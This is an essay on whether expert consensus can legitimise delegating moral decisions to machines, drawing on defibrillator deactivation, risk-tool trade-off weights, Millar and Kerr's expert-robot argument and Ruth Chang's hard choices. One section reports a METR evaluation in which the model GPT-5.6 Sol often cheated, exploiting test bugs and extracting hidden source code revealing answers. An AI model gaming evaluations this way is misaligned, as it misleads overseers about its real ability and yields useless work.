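# Can expert consensus make it legitimate to delegate a moral decision to a machine when there is no agreed evidence?

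## What makes a delegation legitimate, and what does it mean to have no agreed evidence?

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device that doctors implant in people at risk of sudden death from a disordered heartbeat. It monitors the heart's rhythm continuously. When it detects a life-threatening rhythm, it responds within seconds by pacing the heart or giving an electric shock, and no doctor approves the shock first.

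That response depends on two decisions. The first is whether the rhythm is dangerous. The device records each episode, so cardiologists can later judge whether the heart needed the shock. The second is whether the patient should still receive shocks at all. This becomes pressing once the patient is dying, because the shocks hurt and staff can switch them off. Al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, reviewed the records of 1,606 defibrillator patients of a Leiden hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Someone had switched off the shocks before death in 42% of these patients, and the device stayed ready to fire in the rest. No one can tell from a recording which of them got the right treatment.

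A designer here is anyone who determines how the machine will decide, including engineers, companies and those who commission the system. Designers can defend letting a machine read rhythms by pointing to test results. They have no such results for the decision about the dying patient. They may have experts who agree, but it is an open question whether that agreement is enough to make the delegation legitimate.

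### Delegation

Delegation means arranging for a machine to make a decision that a person would otherwise make. The machine makes the decision only in the sense that its output determines what happens.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, give a more demanding definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They count an allocation of tasks as proper delegation only if it also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Two of the features they use to distinguish tasks also separate the defibrillator's decisions. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result, and subjectivity is how far success depends on preference rather than objective fact. Reading a rhythm is fairly easy to verify and not very subjective, whereas the decision to shock a dying patient is hard to verify and subjective. For tasks that are hard to verify,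 Tomašev and colleagues recommend a highly trusted delegate or expensive human oversight. For subjective tasks, they recommend a person who supplies the values and corrects the output as it comes. Neither kind of supervision is practical in the seconds before a shock, so the device applies the values of whoever last set it, perhaps years earlier. Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, call it "relinquishing" when people go beyond assigning a task and give up control, and they expect this above all where nobody has time to review what the machine does.

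### Legitimacy

A delegation is legitimate if those responsible have the moral right to arrange it. The idea of legitimacy comes from political philosophy, where the usual question is what entitles a state to rule. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply it to automated systems that make decisions about people. They treat legitimacy as a relation between someone who can unilaterally make decisions that affect another person's interests and the person affected, whom they call the decision-subject. The relation is legitimate if it meets the conditions that make such power morally permissible among free and equal people. On this account, both the official who acts on a risk score and the engineers and firms who shaped the score need legitimacy.

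Many social scientists call power legitimate when the people under it widely believe that it is rightful, and Abiri (2026) explicitly uses this sociological sense in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Surveys can measure that belief. In figures collected by the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of respondents found automated risk assessment for parole unacceptable, and 57% said the same of automated résumé screening. Such figures matter to anyone who wants a system to last, but they don't show whether a delegation is morally legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect public belief about automated systems in particular to be mistaken: people stop questioning what they use every day, tend to take computation for objectivity, and usually cannot inspect a proprietary system. The public also misjudged Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct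 came out.

Stone and Mittelstadt also argue against confusing legitimacy with good performance. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask who holds a power, how they use it, and for what ends. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how power is used. Expertise bears on how it is used and for what ends, but not on who should hold it, so expertise does not by itself give experts the right to decide for others. They give the example of a friend who is bad with money. You might invest the money better and more carefully, with only your friend's good in mind, and still have no right to manage it.

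The example is persuasive but easy, because the decision obviously belongs to a particular person. In a bail hearing, by contrast, the defendant cannot keep the choice, so someone else has to make it. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, hold that power is legitimate if it serves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt reject this view because someone subject to that power could still ask, "Why you and not me?" They concede that good ends can make using illegitimate power permissible all things considered, as when South Africa's apartheid government enforced its law against murder. Good results therefore matter in their theory, but they don't make power legitimate.

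What would amount to one? Stone and Mittelstadt think the answer varies with the kind of power, and they examine three candidates.

- **Consent** has to be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is judging them, and often cannot go elsewhere, so consent works best where little is at stake.
- **Public reason** is justification by reasons that no reasonable person would reject. It may settle the basics of a constitution. It tends to run out on details such as how much risk or bias a system may carry.
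- **Democratic authorisation** gives each citizen equal influence, through elections, mandates and routes of appeal, over who may hold the power and within what limits. It is the candidate they favour, though they admit that no real democracy achieves equal influence and that legitimacy will therefore come in degrees.

They add an exception to the second of these that is relevant to experts. Public reasons may be enough when the decision-subjects are alike, as in some professional settings where people share many beliefs. For example, surgeons' shared views might justify to them a tool that allocates operating theatres among surgeons, but those views do not justify the tool to patients in the same way.

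Not every automated system needs new authorisation. An insurer that already has the right to set premiums keeps that right when it buys software to set them. Automation requires new authorisation when it brings in a new party or changes the power itself. Stone and Mittelstadt cite COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for American courts, which gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

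### Three ways to lack agreed evidence

A standard for judging decisions as better or worse is agreed when the informed parties accept it and can check it. People say there is "no evidence" for a decision in at least three situations, which need separating because experts can offer something different in each.

Sometimes evidence is missing because researchers have not done studies that they could do. One example is how often implanted defibrillators shock people in their last hours. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* reports that up to 33% of patients with active devices who did not die suddenly were shocked in their last 24 hours. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% of deceased patients had shocks in their last month. The two figures cover different groups, because the Dutch one includes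 people whose shocks were already off. Researchers could measure this directly by removing the device after death and reading its memory, but hospitals do not routinely do so. A Swedish centre that did found that 35% of the patients had an episode of dangerously fast rhythm in their last hour. However, 82% of the patients had received the device after surviving such a rhythm, and al Jaff and colleagues doubt that the result applies to their own patients, most of whom had not.

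A police force can predict where crimes will occur without learning whether patrols prevent them, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Finding out whether patrols prevent crime takes experiments, which cost more than running predictions on old data.

In such cases an expert's opinion estimates something that a study could later measure. The estimate can be badly wrong, and the study would show the error.

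**Disputed weights.** The parties may know the facts and still disagree because they weigh the harms differently. A tool that predicts reoffending wrongly flags some people who would not have reoffended and misses some who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court can choose between two settings. The strict one wrongly flags 200 people and misses 50, while the lenient one wrongly flags 100 and misses 100. Let *w*, the trade-off weight, be the number of wrongly flagged people who count as heavily as one missed reoffender. The total harm is then 200 + 50*w* under the strict setting and 100 + 100*w* under the lenient one, so the strict setting is better whenever *w* is greater than 2. A bigger study would make the four counts more precise but would not help the parties agree on *w*.

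Stone and Mittelstadt use the same trade-off as an example of reasonable disagreement, though the disagreement they describe is partly factual, because people also differ over what prison does to employment, mental health and families. Such a mix of factual and moral disagreement is probably normal. Experts can reduce the factual disagreement and work out what follows from any proposed *w*, but statistical training gives them no way to identify the right value. This is a problem for the division of labour that Stone and Mittelstadt propose, in which legislatures and regulators set the limits and experts make the technical decisions within them. Whoever chooses a risk tool's setting, which looks like a technical decision, also chooses a range for *w*, perhaps without noticing.

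The options may also have **no correct ranking**. A college with one place left might have to choose between an applicant with a stronger academic record and one who has had fewer chances and would bring more to the life of the college. Possibly one is the better choice and the admissions staff cannot see it. But possibly neither is better overall, and they are not equally good either. A choice of this second kind is a hard case. Philosophers dispute whether hard cases exist, but a dying patient's choice between more time and fewer shocks may be one.

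If there are hard cases, they have no right answer, so agreement among experts cannot be a sign that they have found it. Experts can still rule out options that are plainly worse, and they can agree on a single practice so that similar people get similar treatment. Drawing on the work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, Barocas and colleagues distinguish two complaints about arbitrariness. A decision can be arbitrary because the decider is inconsistent, or because the rule has no good reason behind it, however consistently people apply it. A shared practice addresses the first complaint, but the person who loses out may still ask why the practice favours the other side.

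### Consensus, norms and two kinds of expertise

Expert consensus is wide agreement among recognised experts on what people should do in a kind of case. An expert norm is a rule of conduct that a profession teaches and enforces, whether or not studies support it. The defibrillator example shows why the two should not be confused.

In 2010 the European Heart Rhythm Association published an expert consensus statement in favour of switching off a defibrillator's shocks in good time before death, and its American counterpart, the Heart Rhythm Society, takes the same position. Practice has partly changed. At Leiden the share of patients who died with the shocks off rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but nearly all of the steady increase came before 2015, and a third of deactivations took place on the last day of life. Among Leiden patients who died of heart failure, the share was 45% over the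 whole period. Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, found a share of 24% at a Tokyo hospital, though in only 51 patients. Discussion of deactivation has also lagged. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* cites studies in which 27% of patients had discussed it with a professional in 2004 and 35% in 2018.

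These figures do not by themselves show that doctors disagreed with the statement. About a tenth of the Leiden patients died suddenly, with no warning that anyone could have acted on. Al Jaff and colleagues also blame short consultations, limited experience and the unpredictable course of heart failure, and some patients may have wanted to keep the shocks. Still, a designer would have got different answers by asking what cardiologists think should happen and what they do.

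The consensus also combines factual claims with a moral judgment. The factual claims are that shocks are painful and that an active device may keep giving them until the patient dies. Cardiologists have expertise on such facts, and patients can be wrong about them. For example, people with heart failure often overestimate how much the device prolongs life, according to research that al Jaff and colleagues review. But the recommendation also depends on a judgment about when avoiding pain should take priority over prolonging life. Moral expertise would mean making such judgments more reliably than other people do, and it is doubtful that training in cardiology provides it. In one study, about 40% of patients said their religious beliefs were important in thinking about deactivation, and cardiologists have no special authority on those beliefs.

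Experts usually decide who else counts as an expert. Millar and Kerr describe how professors test students over years and then admit them to the profession with a doctorate. For factual expertise, results such as whether patients recover provide some outside check on this process. It is much less clear what could provide that check for moral expertise, and a group that admits only people who share its judgments will agree because of how it chose its members.

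### What different kinds of automation rest on

How the machine gets its decision rule also affects whether a delegation depends on experts or on evidence. Barocas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automation.

In the simplest kind of delegation, programmers translate a rule that people have already written into software. Government agencies do this to work out who is eligible for benefits. The rule may be a law, a policy or an expert norm, and the software is only as well reasoned as the rule. Tests can show whether the code follows the rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. Such tests are useful because programmers make errors and fill gaps in vague policies with their own choices. Software also makes no allowance for situations that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. In one system for allotting state-paid carers, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot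 problems.

Another kind imitates human judgment where nobody has written the rule down. Developers collect past decisions, such as the marks that teachers gave to essays, and train a model to reproduce them. Earlier engineers tried to get experts to state their reasoning so that they could program it, but failed partly because people often cannot explain how they judge. Imitation doesn't require experts to explain their reasoning. It relies entirely on their judgment, and the usual measure of success is how closely the model matches it. A close match can mislead because a model may give high marks for sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without assessing the argument.

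The remaining kind, which Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimization, learns from outcomes. A college picks a target, such as students' later grades, and uses past data to train a model that predicts it from facts about applicants. This is the only one of the three kinds that rests on evidence, because others can measure its accuracy. But the evidence covers only the prediction. People still choose the target, and it can be a poor stand-in for what they want. One American healthcare system used a model to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and the model predicted their future costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. Where no objective record of the target exists, Barocas and colleagues argue, a model that supposedly learns from outcomes is actually imitating human judgment, since a person had to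 decide what counted as an example.

For consequential uses, they ask decision makers to validate the system's accuracy, give people a way to seek a different result, and explain how the target relates to goals that all stakeholders can agree on. A designer cannot meet the last demand when the weights are in dispute.

A designer who wanted a defibrillator to stop giving shocks at the right time before death would have no outcome to learn from, because no one has a record of which patients *should* have had the shocks off. The designer could turn the 2010 consensus statement into a written rule, or train a model on the 671 cases in which the Leiden staff switched the shocks off. The model would learn to copy the staff's timing, including in the 221 cases where they waited until the patient's last day.

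## Why does good evidence seem to justify delegation, and where does that argument stop?

Delegation is easier to defend when a machine only reads heart rhythms or scans, because doctors can usually check the readings later. If such a machine gets better results than doctors, a hospital needs a good reason to keep its doctors in charge, because doing so means accepting worse results for its patients.

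Millar and Kerr turn this thought into a general argument for delegation. They wrote the first version for the We Robot conference in 2012, a year after IBM's question-answering system Watson beat the two most successful players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

### From a good record to a duty to delegate

Millar and Kerr define an expert robot as a machine for which there is strong evidence that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks, of a kind people associate with human expertise, with better results on average than the average human expert. They use "expert" in a weak sense that does not require the machine to understand anything. Human experts often cannot state the rules they follow, and Watson's programmers could not predict its answers from its code. Millar and Kerr conclude that it would be misleading to call Watson a mere tool. But their case for delegation does not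 depend on that conclusion, since it would be equally strong for a tool with the same record.

The rest of the argument comes from evidence-based medicine, in which doctors choose treatments by the best available research and grade that research by its reliability. Millar and Kerr take from it the principle that people ought to choose the option that, on the best evidence, is most likely to produce desirable outcomes. They call the force of this principle the "normative pull" of evidence, and it is why a pharmacist should recommend acetaminophen for a high fever rather than a less effective drug. They then apply the principle to who decides. By definition, there is strong evidence that an expert robot gets better average results, so a hospital that accepts the principle for drugs ought to accept it for robots too. In urgent cases nobody has time to review the robot's answer, so using the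 robot fully means letting it decide.

Good evidence justifies letting a machine make decisions less easily than it justifies using a drug. David Sackett and colleagues, whom Millar and Kerr quote, define evidence-based medicine as combining research with the doctor's own clinical expertise. On that definition, the doctor should take a robot's good record into account, but we need a further argument to show that the doctor should defer to the robot.

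Expert agreement plays a part even when there is good evidence. Millar and Kerr write that a self-driving car counts as an expert driver when its safety record beats the average driver's by a margin that experts have agreed on in advance. Crash data can be used to measure that margin, but not to decide how large it should be before people hand over control.

### When the robot and the doctor disagree

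Millar and Kerr imagine a robot and a human expert working side by side to show that the doctor should give way. If both recommend the same thing, either it turns out well and nobody complains, or it turns out badly and the human is at least as much to blame as the robot. That leaves disagreements, especially urgent ones, where the doctor has time to disagree with the robot but not to work out why they disagree.

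Suppose the hospital lets the robot decide. If the robot is right, the patient lives. If it is wrong, the hospital can still defend its choice by pointing to the robot's better record. If the hospital lets the doctor decide and the doctor is wrong, it has no such defence, because it chose the one with the worse record.

Sometimes a doctor will override the robot and save the patient. Millar and Kerr say that such successes are always moral luck, the philosophers' term for cases where our moral judgment of someone depends on how things happened to turn out. Nothing that anyone knew beforehand distinguished the successful override from the ones that harm patients. They also don't think it helps to allow overrides only when the doctor has "clear" evidence against the robot, because when experts really disagree, both usually think their own evidence is clear. They admit that machines make gross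 blunders, as Watson did when it took Toronto for an American city. They set these blunders aside, though they expect doctors to have trouble recognising them in the moment.

Some arithmetic supports them. They imagine a robot that is right nine times in ten and a human who is right seven times in ten. Suppose the human is a doctor, and each gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. The robot gets 90 right and the doctor gets 70 right, so both are right for between 60 and 70 patients. If both are right for 60, the robot alone is right for 30 and the doctor alone for 10. If both are right for 70, the robot alone is right for 20 and the doctor alone for none. A hospital that sides with the robot whenever they disagree will therefore be right in at least three out of four of those cases.

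But a hospital could allow overrides for some patients and not others. In the version where the doctor alone is right about 10 patients and the robot alone is right about 30, suppose that 8 of the 10 are pregnant but only 2 of the 30 are. If the hospital follows the doctor whenever they disagree about a pregnant patient, and the robot otherwise, it will be right about 96 patients instead of 90. These overrides don't succeed by luck, because the hospital could discover the pattern by recording disagreements and how they turned out. Millar and Kerr's claim is convincing for overrides that rest on a hunch, but "always" is too strong.

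Millar and Kerr also raise a difficulty for their own view. When a doctor makes a mistake, other doctors can tell a court whether the reasoning behind it was sound, but perhaps nobody can follow how a robot reached a wrong answer. The hospital can then say only that the robot usually does better than people. They call it a paradox that evidence-based reasoning leads the hospital to adopt a machine whose individual decisions it has no evidence to explain.

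"Paradox" may be too strong a word, because a record can justify a policy of relying on something without explaining how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. But if the record is the only justification, the strength of that justification depends heavily on how people scored the record.

### Which results are better?

Millar and Kerr refer throughout to "desirable" and "undesirable" outcomes without saying who decides which are which. Their examples make this easy to overlook, since everyone involved wants to avoid the crash or bring down the fever. Diagnosis is often less simple because it can go wrong in two ways, and reducing one kind of error can increase the other.

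Suppose doctors and a machine examine the same 1,000 cases. The doctors miss 40 illnesses and raise 100 false alarms. The machine misses 20 and raises 200. To judge which did better overall, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness. That number is a trade-off weight.

| | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Total harm if a miss counts 10 times | Total harm if a miss counts 3 times |
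|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 40 | 100 | 500 | 220 |
| Machine | 20 | 200 | 400 | 260 |

The machine does better at a weight of 10, and the doctors do better at a weight of 3. If the weight is *w*, the doctors' total is 40*w* + 100 and the machine's is 20*w* + 200, so the two are equal when *w* is 5. Replacing the doctors with the machine prevents 20 misses but adds 100 false alarms, or five for each miss prevented. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is, which the counts don't measure.

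The doctors are more accurate overall, with 140 errors to the machine's 220, but that comparison counts every error equally. This sets the weight at 1, which hardly anyone would choose for a dangerous illness. Whether the machine counts as an expert robot therefore depends on the weight too. The evidence shows that it does worse than the average expert for someone who sets the weight at 3, but better for someone who sets it at 10, in which case the normative pull favours handing over the decision.

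The parties do not have to agree on an exact weight. If everyone's weight is between 8 and 20, they will all prefer the machine. And if the machine missed fewer illnesses and also raised fewer false alarms, they would prefer it at any weight. Millar and Kerr's argument works well in cases like these, and there may be many of them.

A designer can sometimes turn a disputed case into one of these. Diagnostic software often gives each scan a score, and the designer chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Suppose that raising this threshold cuts the machine's false alarms to 100 but increases its misses to 30. The machine now raises as many false alarms as the doctors but misses fewer illnesses, so it is better at every weight. The designer still has to choose between the two settings. The original one prevents 10 more misses but causes 100 more false alarms, so it is better only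 if the weight is above 10. The evidence therefore shows that the hospital should use the machine, but not which setting the designer should choose.

Averages also don't show who bears the errors. Suppose the doctors' 40 misses fall evenly across all patients, while the machine's 20 all fall on one group of 100. That group would have 20 misses under the machine and about 4 under the doctors, so its members could reasonably object to the machine even if they shared everyone else's trade-off weight.

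A different trade-off weight also gives a doctor a systematic reason to override a machine, although Millar and Kerr say the doctor has none. Suppose both estimate a patient's chance of illness at 15%. If *p* is the chance of illness and a missed illness is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm is *p* × *w* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from raising the alarm. Raising the alarm is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*), which is about 9% at a weight of 10 and 25% at a weight of 3. So a machine with a weight of 10 raises the alarm, and a doctor with a weight of 3 overrides it, although their estimates are identical. If the machine's workings are opaque, the doctor cannot tell whether it has detected something new or only applied a different weight.

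Some writers reject the argument even when everyone agrees that delegation would improve results. Delacroix denies that better and more accessible legal services are enough to make wholesale automation of legal work legitimate. She thinks lawyers have a specific responsibility towards clients who are vulnerable in dealing with them, and that moral equality is at stake in how lawyers meet it. She would therefore start with systems that help lawyers meet that responsibility. Her objection resembles the case of the friend who is bad with money.

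### A measurement that depends on the scoring

People can disagree about what counts as success even on tasks designed to be easy to score. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a former frontier model from OpenAI.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of the tasks METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion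 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an earlier model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of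 these a robust measurement.

The differences are large enough to matter in practice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Suppose a firm delegates to Sol a job that takes a skilled person 40 hours. Sol will probably fail if the lowest figure is right, and will probably succeed if either of the other two is.

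The right scoring depends partly on what the firm wants to know. If it needs working software, a program that passes only because the model found the answer key is useless, and cheating should count as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might count the same cheating as a sign of ability. As in the moral dispute about missed illnesses, people have to decide what counts as a good result before they can learn anything from the record, even though the question here is not a moral one.

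METR had an expert norm for this decision, its own standard method, but declined to rely on the figure that method produced. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, but based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Even the highest figure would not have made Sol an expert robot in Millar and Kerr's sense, because a 50% chance of success on long tasks does not show that a model does better than the average expert.

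### Would more data remove the problem?

A defender of Millar and Kerr could reply that these examples show only that people need better evidence. This is partly true for METR. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data on several long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, and further tests could measure how much. In January, METR (2026) also acknowledged that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

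Harder tasks of the same kind would fix that, as Understanding AI observed when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. It also pointed to a deeper difficulty, that these tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results, unlike a lot of human work. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks on it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring has biased such tests towards clear-cut tasks, and that the tests greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can complete inside AI companies.

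*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That result is informative, but success was measured by the opinion of METR's own researchers. Where no automatic check exists, collecting more data can mean collecting more expert judgments, and the data are then no more reliable than the experts who made them.

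The missed-illness example shows more clearly how uncertainty about the facts differs from disagreement about the weights. So far the frequencies have been exact. Suppose instead that they come from a study of 1,000 patients seen by doctors and another 1,000 seen by the machine. Chance alone could have changed the counts quite a lot, and a 95% confidence interval for the break-even weight would run from about 2.5 to 21. Weights of 3 and 10 both fall inside that range, so two people who hold them can't be confident about which option is better, even by their own standards. With 100,000 patients in each group and the same error rates, the interval shrinks to about 4.6 to 5.4. The larger study removes their uncertainty about the facts, and their disagreement about the weights becomes easier to see because each can now be confident that a different option is better.

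Other kinds of data can change the weights themselves. Someone might choose a weight of 3 because they believe doctors will catch a missed illness at the next check-up, before it does much damage. If a study found that many of these patients die before that check-up, that person might move to 12 and come to prefer the machine. Someone who treats a false alarm as a minor nuisance might reconsider after learning how many healthy people go on to have a risky operation. So disagreement about the weights is not in itself a reason to give up on evidence.

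But even complete studies would not settle how much fear, pain and unnecessary surgery is worth accepting to save a year of life, and people who accept the same findings can still disagree about it. There are methods for deciding what to do while people disagree, but they do not derive that tradeoff from the findings.

A survey could ask patients what weight they would choose, and their answers would be as good as any other facts. But if the answers ranged from 3 to 10, the hospital would still have to decide whose weight the machine should use.

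## What changes when the decision is a hard moral case?

When people disagree about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness, one of them may still be right. Perhaps the correct number is 5, and those who say 3 or 10 are mistaken. In a hard case, there is no correct answer about which option is better, so a designer cannot get one by asking experts.

### Why the options are not simply equal

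In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) calls a choice hard when each option is better than the other in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to show that such options are not equal.

Her example is a choice of dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and find neither tastier than the other. Then you add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier than it was. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been exactly equal, the pie with cream would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But you might taste both again and still find neither tastier. In general terms, with every comparison made in the same respect:

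1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

A dying patient could reason in the same way about her defibrillator. Suppose she cannot say whether it would be better to keep the shocks on and perhaps gain some time, or to switch them off and avoid the pain. Her doctor then tells her that keeping them on would probably give her one more good day than she had thought. If the options had been equal, the extra day would make keeping the shocks on the better choice, but she might reasonably find the choice as difficult as before.

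The argument also gives reason to doubt that everyone has an exact trade-off weight. In the earlier example, the doctors and the machine did equally well at a weight of 5. If the machine missed 19 illnesses instead of 20, anyone whose weight was exactly 5 would have to prefer it. Someone who still thinks neither is better may have no exact weight for a designer to find.

Chang says the options in a hard choice are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them although neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains why she thinks comparison is still possible. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference in creativity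 between one sculptor and the next cannot make comparison with Mozart impossible, so we can work back along the series and compare Mozart with Michelangelo too.

### Is there an answer that nobody knows?

Some philosophers think hard choices have a correct ranking that we are not in a position to know. Others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. It might likewise be indeterminate which of two options is better. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument does not by itself rule out vagueness. But she objects that if vagueness were the whole explanation, it would always be rational to settle a hard choice arbitrarily, and that this does not fit how hard choices strike us.

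She has two replies to the view that we are merely ignorant. One is that your own judgment settles some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to you now, so there is no hidden fact for you to have missed. The same is true of some serious choices. A patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches is the authority on which would hurt more, and might judge that neither would hurt more and that they would not hurt equally.

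Chang's other reply is that we don't need knowledge to choose, only enough confidence given what is at stake. If you think you turned off the kitchen lights, you can be confident enough not to go home and check, but you would want more confidence that you hadn't left a baby in the car. She thinks we can likewise be confident enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal.

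These replies work better for some moral decisions than for others. A dying patient has special authority on whether she would find the shocks worse than losing some time, but nobody has such authority over whether a car should kill its passenger or a child. Chang also concedes that the required confidence is harder to reach as the stakes rise, which makes it hardest in life-and-death cases. Some of these choices may therefore have a correct answer that nobody knows.

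Experts' possible contribution depends on which view is true. If the options have an unknown ranking, experts who agree may have found it, provided they judge such things more reliably than other people. If the options are on a par, or it is indeterminate which is better, experts who agree have only adopted a policy, though it may be a useful one.

Experts could also agree that a choice is hard. If a panel of cardiologists, patients and ethicists examined the decision about the shocks and concluded that neither option was better for a certain kind of patient, that would be some evidence that the two options were on a par. It would also give a designer a reason not to build in one option for all such patients on the assumption that it is better.

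### Machines as moral proxies

Jason Millar, who developed the argument about expert robots with Kerr, uses Chang's account to argue that designers should not settle hard cases alone. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (Millar, 2016) presents several invented cases.

Jane received a defibrillator almost ten years ago, and it has saved her life twice. She is now dying of pancreatic cancer and asks her doctors to deactivate it because she fears a painful shock at the moment of death. They agree not to attempt resuscitation, but the doctor in charge of the device refuses to switch it off because he thinks that would be a kind of assisted suicide.

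Mia is an alcoholic who lives alone and has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot, C-bot, so she can go home from hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon it calculates that she has passed the limit in its safety settings and refuses to bring her another drink.

Sarah is in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road and trips in front of a narrow tunnel. The car cannot stop in time. It could swerve into the wall and kill Sarah, but it drives on and kills the child.

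Millar treats each of these machines as a moral proxy, a person or device that makes a moral decision on someone else's behalf. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly acted as proxies for their patients without asking them, even about the end of life. Medicine has since rejected this as paternalism, which means making decisions for people's own good without their consent. Millar argues that a machine that settles a hard case without the user's input puts the user in the same position as those patients. If this was wrong for doctors, he sees little reason to think it acceptable for designers.

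"Paternalism" fits some of the cases better than others. Millar suggests that a company might limit the alcohol to protect itself from lawsuits rather than for Mia's good. Her complaint would be at least as strong in that case, since the company would be restricting her for its own benefit.

While Mia cannot walk, C-bot's refusal to fetch her another drink has much the same effect as locking the cupboard, because she rented it to do what she would otherwise do for herself. This is a reply to the objection that C-bot takes no decision away from her and, like a friend who refuses, merely declines to help and leaves her free to drink.

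The argument depends less on Chang's account than Millar's presentation suggests. Millar calls Mia's decision a hard moral case, but heavy drinking may just be bad for someone recovering from a fall. Even if it is, an adult who understands the risk normally has the right to drink at home. Patients can likewise refuse a treatment that would clearly benefit them. So showing that experts know the right answer would not be enough to refute Millar. If the case is hard, the designer's position is even weaker, because the designer cannot claim that the machine is choosing the better option.

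Jane's case shows how expert agreement can support a patient's choice without giving anyone the right to make it for her. Her doctor disagrees with the cardiologists' consensus, which favours switching off the shocks well before death. Suppose a manufacturer therefore programmed its devices to stop giving shocks whenever the medical record showed that a patient was dying. Jane would get what she wants. But another patient might want to keep the shocks in the hope of living until her granddaughter's wedding, and the device would stop them against her wishes on the basis of the same consensus.

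### What people said about the tunnel

Millar also cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot ethics, to show that users may not accept designers' authority. He reports that 77% of participants denied that engineers had the moral authority to decide how the car should respond in the tunnel case.

The poll was small and informal. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), just over 110 of the robotics website's readers took part, 93 men and 20 women. Asked who should determine the car's response, 44% chose the passenger, 33% chose lawmakers and 12% chose designers or manufacturers. Millar's 77% appears to be the sum of the first two figures. Most respondents preferred someone other than the designers, which is not quite the same as saying that designers could never have the authority.

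The result also gives Millar less support than the headline figure suggests. A third of participants wanted lawmakers to decide, but a law that fixed the car's response would exclude Sarah from the decision just as the designers' code does. The poll also asked people to imagine themselves only as the passenger, never as the child or the child's parents. Even as passengers they disagreed, with 64% wanting the car to drive on and 36% wanting it to swerve.

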